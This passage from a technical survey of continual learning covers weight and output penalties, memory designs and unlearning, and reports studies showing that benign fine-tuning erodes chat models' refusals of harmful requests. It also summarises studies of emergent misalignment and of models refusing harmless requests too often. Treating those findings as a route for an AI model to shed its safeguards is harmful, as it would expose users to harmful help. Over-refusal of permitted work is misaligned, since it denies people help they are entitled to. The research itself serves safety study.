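*Incorporating neuro-inspired adaptability for continual learning in artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a form of the same idea that needs no second copy. It keeps the prior in the formula instead of rewriting it, so the third term becomes a pull towards zero with equal strength for every weight, and the old penalty shrinks in proportion to 1 − β. The result is ordinary weight decay alongside a weaker version of EWC. The two forms are algebraically equivalent before the bell-curve approximations are made.

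If the low-compute form of active forgetting is only weight decay, it might improve any kind of training. Wang and colleagues therefore added active forgetting to joint training and found no improvement, which suggests that the benefit is specific to learning tasks in sequence. On three CIFAR sequences, they again found that most of the gain over EWC came from forward transfer and little from backward transfer. Their printed formula for forward transfer uses accuracy before the network trains on a task, which would be an odd measure of how well it learns that task. But the 2021 experiments also measured accuracy just after training on each task and found the same advantage, so the conclusion does not depend on that formula.

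The extension also splits the network into five narrower ones that run in parallel and together have about as many weights as the original. A shared output layer combines their features. Each narrow network has its own forgetting rate, which is adjusted during training. An additional KL penalty limits how much their predictions on the new task differ. In experiments with EWC, both additions improved accuracy, and using them together gave the most consistent results. The combined system also beat a single network of similar size and a separate learner for each task.

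### What an output version would need

That KL penalty acts on outputs, but it compares the five networks with each other on new data and does not preserve earlier learning. The penalties that control remembering and forgetting all act on weights, which is a weakness of the version with a second copy. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same outputs, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so every output is zero. Pulling the main network towards the copy's weights could therefore move it to a point where neither task works, although the importances and the new-task loss should usually limit this.

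An output version would replace both weight penalties:

L_new(θ) + λ · average over old anchors of D(f_old(x), f_θ(x)) + λ_e · average over new anchors of D(f_e(x), f_θ(x)).

Here f_old is the model before the new task, and f_e is the specialist trained only on the new task. The method would need anchor inputs for the old task, which AFEC avoids storing, and both reference models or their recorded outputs during training. Most importantly, it would need a rule for inputs on which the two models' outputs conflict.

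The renamed capital is such an input. Suppose the old model always answers "Nur-Sultan", while the specialist and the new data always give "Astana". If every term weights the question equally, the loss is lowest when the probability of "Astana" is (1 + λ_e)/(1 + λ_e + λ), the same expression as in the one-weight example. With λ = 3, this is 25% without the specialist, 40% with λ_e = 1 and 63% with λ_e = 4. No finite λ_e brings it to 100%, and a high λ_e weakens the relative protection of every other old answer by the same factor.

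The specialist would also add less in an output version than it does in AFEC. If it has fitted the new labels, matching its outputs on the new data is nearly the same as giving those data more weight. An output version would therefore need anchors that treat individual answers differently, which a second reference model does not provide.

### Separate terms in an attention memory

*Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues, 2026) presents Palimpsa, a design that applies the same balance within a single prompt. A standard language model keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Some newer designs, such as Mamba2, instead keep a table of fixed size and update it at every token. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the table should return that value when it later receives a similar key. New entries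 can overwrite old ones, so reading a long text becomes a continual-learning problem, even though the model's trained weights do not change.

For each row μ of the table, Palimpsa approximately minimises the sum of three terms:

- learning: (β/2)(μ·k − v)², which fits the new value v to the new key k;
- forgetting: (1 − α)‖μ‖²/(2σ²), which pulls the row towards zero, where σ² is the variance of the prior;
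- stability: (α/2) Σ I_j (μ_j − μ_old,j)², which ties each cell to its old value in proportion to its importance I_j.

The model computes β and α from each token. In this design β is the weight of the new entry, not a forgetting rate, and α = 1 − 1/N gives a memory window of N tokens. The first term ties the cells of a row together, so finding the exact minimum would require inverting a matrix for every row. To keep the computation manageable, Palimpsa ignores the correlations between cells, which gives this update for each cell:

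I_new = αI_old + (1 − α)I_prior + βk²,

μ_new = (αI_old·μ_old + βkv)/I_new.

Suppose a cell holds the value 2, and a new token has a key of 1, a value of 0 and a weight of 1. With no forgetting (α = 1), the cell moves to 1.8 if its importance is 9, and to 1 if its importance is 1. If α is 0.5 and the prior importance is 1, the cell with an importance of 9 moves to 1.5. Forgetting shrinks old content and lowers its importance, so the cell becomes easier to change. When forgetting is very strong, every importance stays near the prior and the update takes the same form as Mamba2's.

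Bonnet and colleagues first tested small models on recalling values from long lists of key-value pairs. Tracking importance improved average accuracy, more so on longer lists. In language models with 760 million parameters, tracking importance raised average accuracy on common-sense questions by about half a point. They then took a Mamba2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, replaced the eight layers that had the longest memory windows, and gave the original and modified models the same further training.

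| Test | Mamba2 | With eight Palimpsa layers |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| LongBench, a set of long-text tasks | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Tracing variables through 4,000 tokens | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| Tracing variables through 8,000 tokens | 49.7 | 24.9 |
| Tracing variables through 16,000 tokens | 26.0 | 22.5 |
| Tracing variables through 32,000 tokens | 14.9 | 24.4 |

The modified model degraded much less as the text got longer, and it scored higher than the original at 32,000 tokens. But it lost nearly half the original score at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which is a large loss for most uses. The paper does not explain the loss.

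Separate terms also do not indicate which entries are obsolete. A cell's importance depends on the keys and the weights β, but not on whether the stored value is still correct. If a text calls Kazakhstan's capital "Nur-Sultan" nine times and then reports the new name, the cells for that key are by then the hardest to change. The model can compensate by giving the correction a large β, if it has learned to recognise corrections during training. The recall test would not measure this skill, because all of its pairs remain valid and it rewards keeping them.

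### Moving knowledge before a reset

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine an output penalty with a reset so that the two do not work against each other. Their model has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks take in recent information, and slow blocks hold what should last. Each block can also contain experts, which are small add-on modules. Before a fast block updates, the model stops taking in new data and performs three steps:

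1. Compute. Work out the fast block's new weights from the accumulated gradients, but do not apply them yet.
2. Consolidate. Use the current model as the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights, no longer has that block's old experts, and has a new expert in the next slower block. Train only the new expert, so that the student's outputs match the teacher's.
3. Update. Apply the new weights, reset the fast block's experts and switch on the new expert in the slower block.

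The teacher and student generate the texts used as anchor inputs, so the model needs no stored data. The student gets an extra reward for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did. The output penalty is meant to restore what the reset removes, but in a slower block, so that the fast block can learn again.

On three text-classification tasks with new classes arriving over time, the method was more accurate than EWC and than relying on the prompt alone. In another test, the model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages new to it. With the prompt alone, performance fell sharply when the model had to handle both languages in sequence. With three stages of consolidation, performance nearly matched what the model achieved on each language separately.

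These results support consolidation, but they don't show what the reset contributes, because the ablations remove other parts. In competition mathematics, leaving out the new experts lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by about one point. In a test of learning facts from 200 passages, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 36.2% without "dreaming", a later stage in which the model trains on material it has written. To isolate the reset's effect, Behrouz and colleagues would have to leave the fast experts in place and measure how well the model learns afterwards.

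The design has the same limit as pruning methods. Each consolidation adds an expert to a slower block, and the slowest block has no further block to pass its contents to. The method also copies whatever the teacher outputs, so if the teacher's generated texts still contain "Nur-Sultan", the new expert will learn that too.

### How an output penalty restores what pruning removed

The same mechanism works against a developer who wants to discard old behaviour. Suppose a network's output for an old input is w₁ + w₂, the old weights are (1, 0), and the developer prunes w₁ to remove the answer. The output falls from 1 to 0. If the input is still an anchor and the reference model still outputs 1, the penalty raises w₂ until the output is 1 again, so the developer has freed no capacity. EWC would resist this change to w₂ if w₂ had mattered to the old tasks, but an output penalty allows any weights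 that reproduce the reference output.

Pruning conflicts with the penalty only when it removes something needed to keep the outputs at the anchors the same. Pruning a redundant weight leaves those outputs unchanged, so the penalty stays at zero.

Using the pruned network as the new reference avoids restoring the old answer, but the penalty then preserves whatever the damaged network outputs. Suppose pruning leaves "Nur-Sultan" and "Astana" equally likely. With a penalty strength of 3 and new data that always give "Astana", the probability of "Astana" settles at 63%. This is better than the 25% reached with the original reference, but the penalty still pulls the network towards an even split that is only a side effect of pruning.

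Changing the anchor itself is more effective. The developer can drop it, relabel it with the new answer or lower its weight. The table compares these remedies for the question about the capital, again with a penalty strength of 3. The second column assumes that the question appears as often in the new data as in the anchors.

| Treatment of the anchor | Probability of "Astana" after training | If the new data never ask the question | If the old answer was right after all |
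|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 25% | "Nur-Sultan" stays | The right answer stays protected |
| Drop it | Approaches 100% | The answer may drift | The right answer loses its protection |
| Relabel it | Approaches 100% | The answer becomes "Astana" | The penalty teaches an error |
| Cut its weight to a tenth | 77% | "Nur-Sultan" stays, with less protection | The right answer keeps some protection |

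Relabelling is best when the developer knows the new answer, because it works even if the new data never mention the subject. It turns that part of the penalty into ordinary replay with a corrected label. Dropping the anchor works when the developer knows the old answer is wrong and the new data will supply the right one. Lowering the anchor's weight is better when the developer is unsure. Halving the weight in each round of training raises the probability of "Astana" from 25% to 40% after one round, 57% after two and 91% after five, as long as the new data keep supporting that answer.

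Any of these remedies can fail if other anchors imply the same answer. Suppose four anchors are differently worded questions about the capital, they share the penalty equally, and the model always gives them all the same answer. Dropping one of them raises the probability of "Astana" only from 25% to 31%, and relabelling one raises it to 44%. Anchors that don't mention the capital by name can also favour the old name, such as a question about where Kazakhstan's parliament meets.

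The order of the steps also matters. If the developer changes the anchors first and lets the network learn the new name, any weights used only for the old name no longer affect a protected output. Ordinary pruning can then remove them with little loss in performance.

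## Safety behaviour and outdated facts: which behaviour to keep

Remedies for an outdated answer, such as relabelling its anchor, work only if somebody knows the answer is outdated. A language model uses the same weights to store facts that will become outdated, such as the name of a capital, and behaviour that should survive all later training, such as refusing to help with serious harm. A penalty on output change protects both the facts and the behaviour.

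### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A customer may then fine-tune such a model on data that contain neither harmful content nor refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

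How much fine-tuning weakened safety behaviour depended heavily on the type of data. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding, it complied with 34% to 59%, but after as many school mathematics problems or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. The type of data doesn't reliably predict the effect across models, because the same mathematics problems raised the rate by 23 to 35 percentage points in OLMo-2-13B. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the full weights, and training all the weights damaged safety behaviour more.

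In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 general instructions, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55%, so the damage went well beyond refusals. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the damage was more concentrated in refusals, as harmful compliance rose from 7% to 64% while MMLU fell only from 74% to 70%. When Llama was trained with LoRA instead, its harmful compliance was 2% after 100 examples but 45% after 5,000.

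A model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token before the reply, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models therefore still encoded the distinction, although a probe can't show whether they used it.

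The ease of repair also suggests that the underlying knowledge survives. After the 100-example training, Guo and colleagues used only 10 safety examples to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. They also restored 97% of the fine-tuned model's preference for refusing by copying in the final layer's activations from the safe model. This is weaker evidence about where the damage lies, because those activations almost completely determine the next token anyway.

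Reinforcement learning can weaken refusals too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model with different data at the end of pretraining learned equally well to find greatest common divisors, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in one and 6 in the other. On-policy training keeps a model close to its own answers to arithmetic questions, but those questions include no harmful requests.

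How the developer originally taught the refusals also affects how well they last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that stock refusals are easy to train but easily lost, because they are unlike what the model would otherwise write. Refusals that were more probable under the model and addressed the meaning of the request lasted better.

### Constraining the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to 2% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

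They therefore designed a training objective that limits change at the start of the reply. For each token in a new training answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original safe model. The objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β),

where β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of training r is 1, so w is 1 and the update is the usual one. As the token becomes more probable than it was under the safe model, w falls. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, w is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that.

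Like Learning without Forgetting, the method uses only the new task's inputs, so it needs no stored harmful requests. The table shows its effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally complied with 1.5% of harmful requests.

| New task | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, constrained | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
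| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On the first two tasks, the constraint prevented most of the damage with little loss of the improvement from fine-tuning. In mathematics, it reduced that improvement by about a quarter while preventing a 1.3-point rise in harmful compliance. There was little damage to prevent in Gemma-1.1-7B, because ordinary training on these tasks never raised its harmful compliance above 2.9%.

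### The cost of a broader penalty

Constraining the whole reply can block learning when the new task contradicts the old model. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty on the new task's data could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one field makes a model behave badly in general. After training on subtly bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5 7B gave misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions. With the penalty, this fell to 1.6%.

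They then tested the penalty on three harmless tasks. It raised accuracy on questions about Faroese texts from 42% to 45%, but lowered accuracy in reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a smaller model, from 91% to 88%. The third task was algebra with the meanings of the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swapped. On the three altered versions, the model scored 30% to 38% with ordinary training and 0% to 1% with the penalty.

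This effect is much larger than the example of Kazakhstan's capital suggests. A penalty strength of 0.1, the value used in the experiment, would still let the probability of "Astana" reach 91% there. The order of the KL divergence, the length of training or the way the loss averages over tokens might explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate them.

Adding a few well-chosen examples worked better. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary, harmless answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and removed refusals. Adding 5% of such data reduced misalignment after the medical training to 1.5%, and the model still learned the altered algebra.

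Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several continual learning methods. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. In their version of Learning without Forgetting, the penalty compares internal activations instead of output probabilities.

| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance after coding | Coding score |
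|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Dark Experience Replay was the safest of these methods and lowered the score on each task by less than 3 points. It used stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. In a separate test, in which a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, it made the model refuse 14% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Learning without Forgetting made it refuse 3%. Its results need some caution, because its rate of harmful compliance on each of the three tasks is the same to one decimal place with and without the harmful data, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

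The 66% in the first row is also far higher than the 3.3% that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on the same set of mathematics problems. The tests, training settings and starting models all differed. Qi and colleagues used the developer's own chat version of Llama-2-7B, whereas Alssum and colleagues did their own refusal training with 10,000 examples. The original safety training may therefore affect retention as much as the method used to protect the safety behaviour.

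### When the earlier model is wrong

An earlier model may be too willing to help with harm or too quick to refuse harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied one model with each flaw. They fine-tuned both on coding, German summaries and science questions in sequence, with 500 safety examples mixed into the data for each task. Distillation trained each model to match the original model's logits on these examples, while replay trained it on supplied answers that refused the harmful requests and helped with the harmless ones. The table gives averages over three task orders.

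| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |

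Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. This helped preserve Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but it was bad for Mistral, which still answered nearly half of those requests. Distillation also preserved Llama's unnecessary refusals, most of which ordinary fine-tuning had removed. Forgetting those unnecessary refusals was useful for Llama, even though forgetting its refusals of harmful requests was harmful.

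Choosing good anchors did not solve this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered as anchors. The flaws remained on other requests because the penalty kept the model's general behaviour close to the original model's.

Replay corrected Mistral's harmful compliance but made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the new tasks were similar under all the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the change. When replay was combined with distillation, Mistral still refused 60.5% of harmless requests. Raising the share of harmless safety examples from 30% to 50% under the combined method reduced refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points but increased answers to harmful ones by 1 to 6 points in the two task orders tested.

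The same bias appears in theory when a model learns from human preferences with a KL penalty. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the earlier model gives A a 20% probability, its odds are 0.25 to 1. With a penalty strength of 1, the trained model's odds are the product, 0.375 to 1, so the trained model gives A a 27% probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that replacing KL with another divergence does not remove this bias, because the bias comes from using a reference model.

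### Ten years of web text

Facts about the world pose the opposite problem, because many of them must change. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the *TiC-LM* benchmark from 114 monthly collections of web pages, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on each month in order and tested two main forms of replay. One gave half of each month's training to the new text and spread the rest over all earlier months. The other gave every month so far an equal share, so by the last month less than 1% of the training text was new.

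They also tested EWC and Learning without Forgetting, with the previous month's model as the reference. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows roughly what percentage higher each model's perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the months together. A negative number means the model did better than the one trained on all the months. Every row except the first is for text from about the same time as the latest training data.

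| Test text | No protection | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | Replay, half old | Replay, equal months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text, earlier months | 8.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| General web text, current month | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics answers | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| NumPy documentation | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
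| Wikipedia, changed facts | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2 | 6.9 | −1.1 | 3.2 | 11.9 |

Replay almost eliminated forgetting of general web text. When half the training data was old and the learning rate fell gradually, replay roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Replay also helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s, because the older collections contained much of the useful text.

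Old data made the model's predictions worse on subjects that change faster. The Wikipedia rows show this most directly, although the differences are small. Giving every month an equal share improved predictions of unchanged facts by 0.3 points but worsened predictions of changed facts by 1.2 points.

The much larger loss on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, has a different main cause. Li and colleagues attribute it to replaying too much text from before the library existed. Equal replay also made the model worse at predicting the documentation of older PyTorch versions, where its figure rose from −2.0 to 10.6, and outdated answers can't explain that. Replay can therefore harm a model by crowding out relevant text as well as by repeating outdated facts.

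EWC reduced forgetting by about a third but made the model worse on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Learning without Forgetting performed almost the same as no protection, even on the current month, which suggests that its penalty was too weak to have much effect. Li and colleagues tuned the methods on only the first ten months. The reference also changed every month, so even a stronger penalty would have let small changes build up over 113 updates. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a stronger penalty or a fixed reference would perform.

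### Removing the old answer

Another approach is to weaken an old fact before teaching its replacement. *Forgetting before Learning* (2023) trains a copy of the model on the old facts, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change, scaled by a forgetting rate, from the original model's weights. It then fine-tunes the model on the new facts in the ordinary way.

Suppose the model's logit for "Nur-Sultan" is 4 higher than for "Astana", and training on the old fact would widen the gap to 6. If outputs changed in proportion to the weight change, subtracting that change once would narrow the gap to 2, and subtracting it twice would close it. Training on the new fact would then start from a smaller gap or none. In a real network, the weight change also affects other outputs, and subtracting it does nothing to preserve them.

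In the experiments, higher forgetting rates removed more old knowledge, and LoRA removed less than training all the weights. After the forgetting step, the model began to answer some questions with irrelevant text. In one example, the model learned the new fact even though the old one had survived the forgetting step, and in another it never learned the new fact.

Machine unlearning adds explicit protection for everything else. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual formulation. A developer chooses a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Training then minimises

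L_forget + λ · L_retain.

Ideally, the resulting model would match one trained from scratch without the forget set. Khan and Swaroop's penalty can achieve this in simple models.

The retain term is often functional regularisation. *CALIBURN* (2026) describes a widely used version, which averages KL(current model‖original model) over the retain set. KL in this order only lightly penalises the current model for losing replies the original would give, which makes it a questionable choice for a retain term.

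*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains the model to give a chosen replacement, such as a refusal, on the forget set and to match the original model on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. If the model gives the replacement a probability of one in a million, the KL loss is 13.8, but the Jensen–Shannon loss cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The Jensen–Shannon loss also has smaller gradients, so a very unlikely target causes less abrupt updates.

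Adding the two terms lets a developer trade some forgetting for better retention, but this trade may be unacceptable if the forgetting is required. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) instead treats forgetting as a constraint. Its method first finds an update that meets the constraint, then reduces the model's drift from the original while still meeting it. In a test of removing copyrighted text from Llama-2-7B, the model produced by this method reproduced the least of the text and had the highest MMLU score among the methods compared.

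### Who or what makes the selection

Each of these methods needs a way to decide what to keep. The simplest is a task label. Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and protect all of it, just as Li and Zeng's classifier drops whole tasks. A label is usually too coarse, because if "safety" covers everything the earlier model did with sensitive requests, it includes both Llama's necessary and unnecessary refusals.

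Replay schedules and forgetting factors select by date, which requires no judgement about content. They typically fail when old material is still true or new material is already outdated. Old mathematics text was still useful in *TiC-LM*. New collections can contain outdated pages, because a collection's date records when somebody copied a page, not when its contents were true. Performance on Wikipedia facts often peaked years after the model had trained on the corresponding month.

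People can instead specify what should change, in a forget set or a set of supplied refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines which requests a model should refuse, trains it on refusals to those requests, and uses a KL penalty to keep its answers to all other requests close to its earlier ones. Such lists can correct a flaw that distillation would preserve, but they are incomplete. A forget set may omit a question that implies the old name of a capital, and a list with too few harmless requests can teach a model to refuse too much, as happened with Mistral.

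An algorithm can also generate the list. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with its untrained base on harmful questions and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. This saves human effort, but the selection doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones, since a word such as "cannot" may begin either.

Soft Resets and similar methods rely on an estimated rate of change. They typically err by applying one rate to everything stored in a layer. They are also poorly suited to protecting refusals. Harmless fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing such requests without any new example becoming harder to predict, and the estimate would not reflect the loss.
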